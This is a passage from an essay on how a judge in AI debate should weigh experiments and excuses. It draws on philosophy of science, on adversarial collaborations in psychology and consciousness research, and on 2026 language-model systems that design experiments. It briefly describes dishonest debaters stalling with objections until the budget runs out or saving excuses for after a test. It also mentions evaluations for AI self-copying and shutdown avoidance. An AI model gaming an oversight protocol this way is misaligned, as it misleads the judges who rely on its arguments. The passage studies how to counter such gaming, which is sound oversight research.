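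Lakatos therefore held that an experiment becomes crucial only in hindsight. The standard example is Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure by giving the ether new properties, and Lakatos argued that physicists came to see the experiment as decisive only after Einstein had offered them a better theory. He called this "the end of instant rationality". Allchin writes in *Crucial Tests?* that Lakatos was denying that one experiment could decide between theories "on a grand scale". A leaf claim about one training run is much narrower than a theory of space and time, so a debate judge has less reason to wait for hindsight.

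However, Lakatos's account of the chemist William Prout suggests that experiments can mislead a judge even about fairly small claims. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and his supporters blamed impure samples. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. Yet ordinary chlorine, with an atomic weight of about 35.5, later turned out to be a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which no chemist of the time could have separated. A judge who ruled against Prout in 1860 would have been partly wrong despite having good reasons.

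### Dividing the blame

Duhem thought that scientists need "good sense" to decide which assumption to give up. Many philosophers found this too vague, and some have turned to probability. The judge can work out how much a failed prediction should lower its confidence in each assumption, instead of blaming just one.

Take Rerun 2, which retrains the full model without the new data. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and thinks there is a 10% chance that the run will load a saved copy of the new data by mistake. If the run is sound, accuracy recovers with probability 0.95 if A is right and 0.05 if B is right. If the run is faulty, nothing relevant has changed, and accuracy recovers with probability 0.05 whoever is right. When accuracy stays low, the judge's probability for A becomes

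$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95}{(0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95) + 0.95} \approx 0.13 .$$

Without the possible fault, it would have been 0.05. The probability of a fault rises from 10% to 17%, so A's excuse becomes somewhat more plausible, but B is still clearly more likely to be right.

Now suppose the judge had started at 90% for A because of strong earlier evidence. The same result leaves A at 57% and raises the probability that the run was faulty to 43%, so A's excuse is well worth checking. If the judge can confirm from the logs that the run was sound, A falls to 32%. If the logs confirm that it used the new data, the result is uninformative and A goes back to 90%.

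A recovery would have been much less open to doubt. Starting from even odds, it would put A at 94.5%, compared with 95% if the run were certainly sound. As with the rough disc, this fault can hide a recovery but can hardly cause one. Where possible, the judge should prefer tests whose likely faults could not produce the surprising result.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the same reasoning to Prout in their 1989 textbook *Scientific Reasoning*. They imagined a chemist who was 90% confident in Prout's idea and 60% confident in the methods of purifying and weighing chlorine. They assumed that a measurement of 35.83 was twice as likely if Prout was right and the methods were bad as it was if Prout was wrong. After that measurement, the chemist's confidence in Prout's idea fell only to 88%, while confidence in the methods fell to 7%.

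The method explains why sensible people might respond differently to the same failure, but it can also make stubbornness look reasonable. Someone who starts out 99% confident in a claim can keep blaming the instruments for a long time. A judge in a debate should therefore be able to say where its starting confidence came from, especially if a persuasive debater supplied it.

### How to tell whether an instrument works

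The calculation needs a probability that the equipment is working, but at the frontier of science that can be what researchers disagree about. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. His main case was Joseph Weber, who announced around 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed the right answer to judge which detectors were good, but they needed a good detector to find the right answer. Collins argued that the data alone could not settle the dispute and that physicists ended it partly by social means, such as reputation and persuasion.

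Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, disagreed. He argued that scientists have independent ways to test an instrument, such as checking that it reproduces a known effect or detects a signal they have planted. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses into their detectors and found that their method of analysis detected the pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, but the critics found nothing even when they applied his method to their data. Weber had also reported matching signals from his detector and another laboratory's, but the two records turned out to use clock times about four hours apart. Franklin concluded that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, even if no single reason was conclusive.

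The executor could plant a signal too. It could add a batch of deliberately mislabelled items to the old training data, confirm that accuracy falls, then remove those items with the same software it will use for Rerun 2. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal isn't working. A debater might object, as Weber did, that the planted errors differ from the real ones. The judge can then ask what the difference is and why it would affect software that only deletes files.

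Deborah Mayo would ask whether the test was severe, a standard she sets out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and would very probably have fitted it less well if the claim were false. Rerun 2 is a fairly severe test of A's claim, because accuracy would stay low 95% of the time if B were right. Rerun 1, which uses a small copy of the model, is not a severe test, because it comes out positive 40% of the time even when B is right. Mayo's standard doesn't depend on how plausible the judge found each side at the start.

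Mayo applies the same standard to excuses. Before A can blame the failure on a saved copy of the data, the claim that the run used one has to pass a severe test of its own, such as a search of the logs that would very probably find nothing if the claim were false. This is stricter than the calculation with probabilities, in which even an unchecked excuse counts somewhat in the loser's favor.

### What the judge can require

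A judge in an AI debate has some advantages over these scientists, mainly that it needs only a verdict, not the loser's agreement. Walsh reached the right verdict within weeks, so by that measure the Bedford test succeeded. The debate's designers can also assign the reward automatically, so the loser can't reclaim its stake.

The judge can also require the debaters to commit to more in advance than Hampden did. Before the run, each debater would list the auxiliary assumptions its prediction depends on, such as "the run uses only the old data" and "the test set is correctly labelled". The executor could start with the assumptions that are easiest to check. After the run, neither debater could dispute an assumption it had already accepted unless it brought new evidence.

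Debaters need to commit to their predictions before the experiment is run, because the judge often depends on them to explain what their claims imply. Some philosophers have doubted that the timing of a prediction matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a result fits a claim equally well whether the claim was proposed before or after it. That is right if everyone already knows what the claim implies.

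An honest debater may still fail to foresee a real fault, so a complete ban on new objections would be too strict. Karl Popper's definition of an ad hoc excuse, one that explains the difficulty but that nobody can test independently, suggests a compromise. The judge could accept a late objection only if the debater names a check that could prove it wrong. Hampden could have met this standard when he suggested, after the canal test, that the water might rise and fall in a series of short curves. Wallace replied that a marker a mile beyond either bridge would settle the question, because the water there should be eight or nine feet below the level at the midpoint if the Earth is round, but higher than at the bridge if Hampden was right.

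The disputed assumption then becomes a leaf claim, which the debaters can argue about and test like any other. But winning this smaller dispute shouldn't win the debate. If A proves that the run used the wrong data, the judge should disregard the result and return to its earlier odds. A debater who was ahead before the test therefore still has a reason to discredit it. The incentive is weaker if the odds were even, because discrediting the result only returns the debater it went against to 50%.

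### Does the chain of disputes end?

Logic alone doesn't limit how many excuses a debater can make for rejecting an experiment's result. Debater A can say that the run used a saved copy of the data, then that the log is wrong, then that the program that checked the log has a bug. When debaters disagree about a long computation, halving it always leaves a smaller dispute, but a new excuse may not narrow the dispute at all.

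Each new excuse makes the loser's case less likely if all the excuses must be true together. By the end of Lakatos's story, the Newtonian needs a hidden planet, a dust cloud and a faulty satellite. If these are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. The judge can stop investigating once the remaining excuses are too unlikely to change its verdict. If it thought both sides equally likely before the experiment, it can often stop immediately, because a fault that makes the result uninformative cannot put the loser ahead. A fault that could reverse the result, such as swapped labels on the two versions of the model, is still worth checking for.

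The budget also limits the chain, so the rules must cover what happens if the money runs out during a challenge. If an unresolved challenge cancelled the result, a dishonest debater could keep raising objections until no money was left, much like the stalling that Kovařík and Carey describe. It seems better to let the result stand with reduced confidence and to make the challenger pay for checks that find nothing. Under this rule, an honest debater would sometimes lose when a correct objection was expensive to check.

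A short list of checks would probably be enough for most software experiments, because engineers already know what a working training run looks like. Weber's gravitational-wave detectors were harder to check because nobody had ever observed a gravitational wave. If the debaters can't agree on any known case that would show the equipment works, the judge has good reason to leave the question open.

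## What has happened when human opponents designed a test together?

Some scientists have tried to prevent arguments of this kind through adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree design an experiment together and write down what each result would mean, often with a neutral party to moderate. This is the closest human practice to the procedure proposed for debate.

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes his first attempt at this kind of collaboration, about forty years earlier. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the part attention played in an effect in visual perception that they were studying. He designed experiments whose results he thought her theory couldn't explain, and she agreed beforehand that the results he expected would contradict it. The results came out as he expected,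 but each time she found an explanation within minutes that saved her theory. When she finally tested his view and the result contradicted it, he did the same.

Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of knowing the result. To foresee an excuse, people have to start from their own theory and find an extra assumption that would lead to a result they don't believe in. That is hard, so they concede for the time being. Working backwards from a known result is much easier, so even a sincere advance commitment may not last.

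### Three disputes in psychology

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) identifies what seems to be the first explicit case, a 1988 study of goal setting by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke. Latham had found that people did equally well whether they helped to set a goal or somebody assigned it to them. Erez had found that assigned goals worked worse. With Locke as mediator, they designed four experiments together and traced much of the difference to how the experimenter assigned the goal. Latham's instructions had given a reason for the goal, while Erez's had curtly told people what to do. Assigned goals worked as well as shared ones if they came with a reason, and worse if they didn't, which fit both sides' earlier results but contradicted their general claims.

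Kahneman's hardest collaboration was with Ralph Hertwig, over a puzzle about a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice. In one well-known version, 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that this error disappears when people estimate how many of a hundred such women fit each description, and that some readers had misunderstood the word "and". Kahneman disagreed. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist both men trusted, served as arbiter, and the three published their experiments in 2001.

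The error appeared in some versions of the question but not in others. According to Kahneman, both sides had made predictions that failed, as happened in all three experimental collaborations he had taken part in by then. He came to think this was likely and even desirable. Researchers working alone tend to pick experiments that will probably support them, while an opponent pushes for ones that might prove them wrong.

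Kahneman and Hertwig also argued about what they had predicted, so their published protocol has the arbiter keep records. It requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and lets each propose another experiment after seeing the results. This is a sensible way to deal with excuses people think of only afterwards. A judge in a debate could copy it by holding back part of the budget for a second test, although this would leave less for the first test and probably make it weaker.

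Kahneman later disagreed with Matthew Killingsworth about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once income reached about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth used phones to ask 33,391 working Americans at random moments how they felt, and reported in 2021 that happiness kept rising well beyond that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, again with Mellers's help, and published the result in 2023.

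Kahneman and Killingsworth had both been partly right. Happiness rose with income among people at every level of happiness up to $100,000 a year, but above that it no longer rose significantly among the least happy (summarised in Rohrer and Wenz, 2024, *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*). Kahneman accepted that his plateau applied only to an unhappy minority. Most people had given positive answers to the questions in his older survey, so it could detect misery but couldn't distinguish contented people from very happy ones. Killingsworth accepted that the average he had studied had hidden the plateau.

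Rohrer and Wenz praise the collaboration but object to its conclusion that more money relieves unhappiness only up to $100,000. The data compare different people with different incomes, so they don't show what a raise would do for any of them. The unhappiest people in a rich group also may not be the ones who would have been unhappiest in a poorer group. Neither Kahneman nor Killingsworth had much reason to attack an assumption they shared. Two debaters could also share a mistaken assumption, so a judge shouldn't treat their agreement as proof that an assumption is sound.

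### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration, Cogitate, tested two rival theories of what happens in the brain when people are conscious of something. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene defends, holds that the brain broadcasts information about that thing across a wide network, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this network. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

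Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and pass marks beforehand, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results from 256 participants. They watched pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few rare targets. The researchers recorded 120 participants with functional MRI, which is good at showing where brain activity happens, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is better at showing when. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. For MRI and MEG, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

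The first prediction concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. A theory passed if a computer program could use activity in the brain region favoured by that theory to identify both what kind of thing a person saw and which way it faced. Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use activity at the back of the brain to identify which way a face was turned, but it couldn't do so with prefrontal activity recorded by electrodes or MRI. Prefrontal MEG recordings gave 35% accuracy, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere. IIT therefore did better, although its supporters hadn't considered this prediction critical to the theory.

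The theories also disagreed about timing. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, whereas IIT predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture stayed visible. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two predicted bursts. The same analysis found both bursts in ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect the pattern. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the picture lasted, so IIT passed this test. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

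IIT failed most clearly on connections between brain regions. It predicted that early visual areas and the areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised throughout the experience. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted. Workspace theory's predicted link with the prefrontal cortex also failed to appear on the agreed measure, though it did appear on another measure the team tried afterwards. Supporters of IIT could fairly reply that only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this small sample but think the study was still the best test of IIT's prediction so far.

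The researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They had agreed beforehand on which predictions mattered most but had no formula for combining the results, and they called for one. A judge in a debate would face the same difficulty. The pass marks specified the results each theory needed, but nobody had agreed on the probabilities a judge would need to calculate a likelihood ratio.

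Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) adds that the experiment could never have refuted either theory outright, because it tested ideas about where the theories' mechanisms sit in the brain rather than the theories' central claims. The article also describes a much clearer concession by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and when the time was up, he conceded and gave Chalmers wine. The bet had a deadline, and settling it didn't require anyone to agree on which theory was true.

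### What the theorists did next

Kahneman had predicted that the theorists in these projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and for workspace theory that at least partly happened. The study's original protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), was published before the results and predicted a burst at the end of a picture "if this offset is consciously detected". The burst was missing, which surprised Ferrante and colleagues because they thought participants' experience had obviously changed when a blank screen replaced the picture.

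Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up in animals in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They call the burst only a "weak theoretical commitment", since an animal may not notice the end of a picture that has nothing to do with its task. Workspace theory can now pass the timing test without the burst. In 2023 the theory's supporters also said that prefrontal activity could die down while a person kept seeing the same picture, but in the new protocol the theory predicts that the workspace will actively maintain the picture for as long as the animal is conscious of it.

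The excuse about the missing burst has some basis, because the condition was in the original protocol. But the designers made a mistake by not agreeing on a way to check it. If they had asked some participants to report when each picture disappeared, they would have known whether the condition held. Gibbons and colleagues suggest a partial check. If animals notice the end of a picture only some of the time, recordings from when the pictures end might fall into two distinct groups.

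IIT's supporters, by contrast, kept their failed prediction about sustained synchrony, and the new experiments will test it again with finer instruments. The team will record individual neurons in macaques and mice. They will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, stimulating it electrically in the macaques and silencing it with light in the mice. Cogitate could only observe which regions were active during an experience, but interfering with the prefrontal cortex can show whether the rest of the brain needs it to represent what the animal sees. The researchers plan to continue until the evidence for or against each effect reaches 10 to 1 or they reach a limit, such as 15 recording sessions for each macaque.

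Even so, both theories could pass the interference test. Workspace theory passes if disturbing the prefrontal cortex changes how well a program can read the picture from the parietal cortex, further back in the brain (in mice, the reading has to get worse). IIT passes if the program can still do better than chance from the parietal or sensory areas. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, with guessing at 50%, both sides could claim success. The test would clearly separate them only if accuracy stayed the same or fell to 50% everywhere. Before paying for a test, a debate judge should check whether one result could satisfy both sides, even when both debaters have committed to precise pass marks.

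Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that other theories share several of the predictions Cogitate tested, so a failed prediction counts against all of them. Gibbons and colleagues accept this and say they won't treat their own results as definitive proof for or against either theory.

### A dispute that an AI tool helped to organise

A smaller dispute ended more neatly. People who look at a display of many faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to an ethnic minority. Two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when that group is also a minority in their own community. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* how they used large language models to help settle the disagreement.

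The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show where the camps disagreed, and drafted experiments. The researchers then refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities separately, to distinguish the effect of being rare in the display from that of being rare in everyday life. Participants overestimated minorities in general, and did so more when the ethnic group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

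It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the AI tool. The dispute was narrow, the experiment suited it well, and the team included Mellers, who had been arbitrating such disputes for more than twenty years. Mellers and colleagues say they didn't compare their method with ordinary adversarial collaboration. A real comparison would need many similar disputes, with the tool assigned to some of them at random.

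### Two hundred and fifty questions about AI risk

An exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how badly the search for a good test can go. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

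For eight weeks in the spring of 2023 they argued online and on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

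The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. With the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by around 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

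A short-run question usually narrows a gap only if the two sides forecast its answer differently. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% thinks a certain finding has a probability of 0.6, and would move to 35% if it came and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% gives it a probability of 0.2, and would move to 4.2% or 0.2%. If the real probability is 0.4, the average gap afterwards is

$$0.4\,(35-4.2) + 0.6\,(10-0.2) = 18.2$$

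points, down from 24. Had both given the finding a probability of 0.4, the average gap would have stayed at exactly 24, since neither forecast would move on average. Some questions would even widen the gap on average, and Rosenberg and colleagues kept a separate list of those.

Part of the trouble was that the two groups wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI system actually seeking power. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. No test that finishes by 2030 can show whether a catastrophe would come in 2080 or 2400. A debate judge who meets a claim like this should make the debaters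 break it down further before asking for experiments.

### Who is missing from the record

Nobody knows how often adversarial collaborations fail, because researchers seldom publish the failures. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their collaborations, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. People who suspect that their theory is weak may also never agree to collaborate.

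Of those who replied, about 34% said somebody had changed their mind, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. No one thought the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would take part in another, and most thought the work was better than their usual research.

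The arbiters' accounts may be the most useful, since they had less to defend. They could see which experiment each team would have run alone, and thought these experiments would often have led the teams to confident but contradictory conclusions. One arbiter who had overseen several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results hadn't justified it and that both sides had usually exaggerated.

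Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a blog post by a critic of psychology's research habits, argues that these projects rarely decide anything and proposes using AI to declare a winner. An AI verdict would help when the evidence favours one side and the researchers are too polite or stubborn to admit it. It would have done harm in Latham and Erez's dispute over goal setting, because each was right about their own instructions, so whoever was declared the winner would have been wrong about the other's.

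### Disputes that no experiment can reach

McQueen and Müller, a philosopher and a physicist, wrote their 2026 template for disagreements where there is nothing to measure, after each had criticised a theory of the other's. First, the critic and the theory's advocate agree on its weak points and on what would count as answering an objection. Next, the critic must explain and defend the strongest version of the theory, while the advocate corrects mistakes. The critic may raise objections only after doing this, and the advocate reviews them to remove any misunderstandings. The advocate then tries to answer the objections using only what is already in published versions of the theory.

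These two steps repeat until either the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has saved the theory or the advocate admits that the theory needs revision. In their first project, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse. They used a worked example in place of an experiment. They built the smallest one they could and found that the equations needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms to do what the theory required.

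A judge could borrow the second step, since a debater who must state its opponent's claim to the opponent's satisfaction can't keep attacking a distorted version of it. But McQueen and Müller designed the template to produce progress worth publishing. If the advocate easily answers every objection, they say the collaboration hasn't succeeded yet, whereas a judge would accept that outcome as a verdict. The procedure also depends on two people who are willing to help each other argue well.

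### Opponents with no reputation to defend

AI debaters won't necessarily be more open-minded than human opponents just because they have no careers or reputations to protect. Training rewards them for winning, which may be a stronger motive than reputation. Human opponents also publish a paper together, so both gain if the work is good. Many of the people Isch and colleagues surveyed advised choosing a humble and curious opponent, but designers of a zero-sum debate can't count on finding one.

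However, the benefit Kahneman saw in having an opponent choose the experiments comes from the opponent's wish to expose a weakness and doesn't depend on good manners. A debater trained to win has the same incentive. Neutral laboratories and careful records should also carry over to AI debate, because they were meant to work between people who didn't trust each other.

Because AI debaters are software, the judge could also address the problem that Kahneman and Treisman couldn't solve. Before the experiment, the judge could tell a copy of each debater that the result had gone against it and ask for its best explanation. The copy would work backwards from a result, as Treisman did, but the judge would still have time to add a check for each excuse. In Cogitate, a defender of workspace theory who was asked to explain an imaginary failure might well have said that participants hadn't noticed the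 pictures disappear. A cunning debater could save its best excuse for after the experiment, so the judge would still need to limit late objections.

In training debates with known answers, designers could also count how often a loser's late objection is correct and use that rate to set the judge's starting confidence in such objections.

When human opponents have designed a test together, both sides have often turned out to be partly right, and a debate protocol should allow for this. If the judge always had to name a winner, debaters would be pushed to defend claims that are too broad. Had the dispute over goal setting been a debate, the most useful move would have been to say that assigned goals work when they come with a reason. Debaters should be free to narrow their claims like this until the experiment starts, and the judge could give some credit to whichever debater first names the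 condition the result depends on.

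## What has happened when AI systems proposed the tests?

Two projects in 2026 replaced the human opponents with language models. In both, AI agents represent rival theories in psychology, propose experiments that should distinguish between them, and revise the theories after seeing the results. These systems carry out most of the procedure proposed for AI debate, although the researchers were trying to improve psychology and weren't studying debate.

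### A true theory that lost

The system Chandramouli and colleagues built in April covered three theories of how people learn to sort things into categories. In the generalized context model (GCM), people compare a new object with examples they remember. In RULEX, they learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. In SUSTAIN, they group similar objects into clusters and start a new cluster when an object surprises them.

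A tool running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 first turned each theory into programs that predict people's answers. The system identified where the predictions diverged and summarised this for the agents. The agents proposed experiments, and the system ran the one with the highest expected information gain. It then updated the probability of each theory and let the agents interpret the result, criticise each other and adjust their models and auxiliary assumptions before the next cycle.

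A program that followed one of the theories supplied the answers instead of people, so the researchers always knew which theory was true. They used four levels of noise, from 0% to 40% random answers.

| True theory | No random answers | With random answers |
|---|---|---|
| GCM | Always recovered | Always recovered, even at 40% |
| SUSTAIN | Always recovered | Mostly recovered, but less reliably at 40% |
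| RULEX | Always recovered | Recovery falls quickly, and fails above 10% |

When RULEX was the true theory and the answers were noisy, its margin over its main competitor became negative, so a false theory came out ahead. This happened even though nobody had cheated and the system had picked its experiments by the textbook rule.

Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the tool that wrote the programs produces GCM and SUSTAIN models more readily than RULEX ones. If they are right, the experiments partly compared how well the tool had written each program. An honest debater could lose in the same way if its claim was true but hard to turn into exact predictions. A better experiment wouldn't help much, because the judge would still compare the result with a bad prediction.

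### Ten studies on 250 people

In June, the same three researchers, with a larger team, moved on to experiments with human participants. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Participants see several experts' ratings of two fictitious products, along with how accurate each expert is, and then choose the better product.

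Psychologists have three standard theories of how people make such choices. According to "take-the-best", people follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently. Under "tallying", they count the experts on each side. Under the "weighted-additive" theory, they add up the ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate experts. The researchers start AutoCog with two theories, and it repeats a cycle of four stages.

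1. Two agents each propose an experiment in which their own theory should do better than the other, and a way to measure the difference. The system simulates both theories and accepts a proposal if the measure clearly separates them with 25 participants.
2. The system recruits 25 people online for each of the two experiments and records their choices.
3. It simulates each theory on every experiment so far, including those that the other side proposed. Another agent, the arbiter, compares the simulations with the real choices and decides which theory needs work.
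4. A further agent revises the weaker theory or replaces it. The system scores each new version against all the earlier experiments and keeps the best one.

In the first human run, each expert either approved or disapproved of a product, and AutoCog started with take-the-best and the weighted-additive theory. It ran ten studies on 250 people over five cycles. Payments to participants totaled $200, at 80 cents each.

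The researchers measured a theory's error by averaging the squared differences between the share of people who chose each product and the share the theory predicted. For the best theory AutoCog had produced so far, this error fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth, which means the typical error in a predicted share fell from about 30 percentage points to about 10.

In the winning theory, people raise the experts' stated accuracy to a power that differs from person to person. A power of 1 gives the weighted-additive theory, a power near 0 gives tallying, and a high power gives take-the-best. Both of the theories AutoCog started with were therefore right about some people, much like the two sides in many human collaborations, and a judge who had to pick one theory would have missed this.

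The theory appeared by the second cycle, and none of the six later studies led AutoCog to replace it. It did less well on data from an older study that AutoCog had not used. Its error there was 0.038, a typical miss of about 19 points, compared with 23 points for the weighted-additive theory. It was still the best of the theories the researchers compared, but by a much smaller margin than AutoCog's own studies might suggest.

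### When the data fell between both rivals

Before recruiting people, Jagadish and colleagues tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. In the case they describe in most detail, the participants followed the weighted-additive theory, but AutoCog's agents started with take-the-best and tallying, so each agent was defending a false theory.

One experiment used pairs of products on which the two theories, take-the-best and tallying, disagreed. The simulated participants followed take-the-best at a rate between the two theories' predictions, but closer to tallying's. A judge who could only choose between the two would have chosen tallying. The arbiter instead concluded that the number of supporting experts and their accuracy must both matter, and asked for a new theory. The agent that revises theories then proposed the weighted-additive one.

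That theory is in the textbooks, so a language model's training data certainly includes it. The researchers also tried six strategies that few people would think of, such as always repeating the previous choice or trusting the least accurate expert. For four of them, AutoCog found the exact strategy in at least two of three runs. For the other two, choosing against the majority and using only one expert, it needed 20 cycles to produce theories that behaved similarly.

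AutoCog also tolerated more noise than the earlier system had. When the researchers replaced half of the simulated choices with coin tosses, its theories predicted behaviour about as well as they had without noise. But a language model that compared the theories with the true strategies rated their similarity at 0.60 out of 1, down from 0.70. A theory can predict choices correctly and still be wrong about the strategy behind them, which matters if the debaters' leaf claim is about the strategy.

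### A follow-up that left out the closest rival

In a second run, the researchers let the experts give numerical ratings. AutoCog discarded both of its starting theories, take-the-best and tallying, within two cycles. After ten more studies, it had two new ones. In the first, ratings have diminishing returns, so going from 0 to 1 impresses people more than going from 4 to 5. In the second, people treat any rating above a threshold as good enough.

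The two theories had the same error, 0.018. One of them was a revision made after the last experiment, so no experiment had been designed to distinguish that exact pair. The researchers broke the tie themselves, preferring diminishing returns because it made bolder predictions. It had predicted a nearly 50–50 split for only 20% of the product pairs, compared with 54% for the threshold theory.

They then registered three predictions of the diminishing-returns theory and tested them on 150 new people. The first was that people would follow it more often than an older theory when the two disagreed. People did, by 26 to 36 percentage points, depending on which of the three standard theories it was compared with.

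The second prediction was about equal advantages at different points on the scale. For example, one product gets a 1 and a 4 from two experts, and the other gets a 0 and a 5. People chose the product with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time.

The third prediction was that a preference would weaken if the researchers raised every rating by the same amount. This was the weakest result. The share choosing the expected product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, a difference of 2.9 points. The researchers' preregistered one-sided test gave $p = 0.036$, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 6.1 points, which includes zero.

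All three tests could have counted against the new theory, so it is a good sign that it passed. But the older theories in the first test had already lost, and the researchers left out the threshold theory that had tied for first place. Under that theory, somebody who treats any rating of at least 1 as good enough would also prefer the 1 and 4 to the 0 and 5, and would also lose that preference when all the ratings are high. A debate judge should keep part of the budget until the debaters have finished revising their claims, then use it for experiments that distinguish the remaining versions.

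### What the choice of experiment was worth

Jagadish and colleagues also checked whether AutoCog needed its agents to design the experiments. They replaced the agents' designs with random ones and tried to recover three known strategies, with three runs per strategy.

| True strategy | Agents' designs | Random designs |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Repeat the previous choice | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
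| Trust the least accurate expert | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Almost any experiment would work for the familiar strategy, but the unusual strategies seem to need a designed test. Three runs per strategy are too few to estimate the size of the advantage.

They also compared partisan agents with a neutral one, which was told it had no stake in either theory. The partisan and neutral designs separated the theories about equally well, and both did much better than random designs. The only clear difference was that the partisan agents recovered the habit of repeating the previous choice in all three of their runs, while the neutral agent recovered it in none of its three. If the framing had no effect and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three successes would fall in the partisan runs one time in twenty.

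There is little evidence yet that an AI advocate designs better tests than a neutral AI system would. This matters because a neutral proposer would have no reason to offer a useless or biased test. Opponents may still be worth having, because a neutral model could overlook a weakness that an opponent rewarded for finding it would notice.

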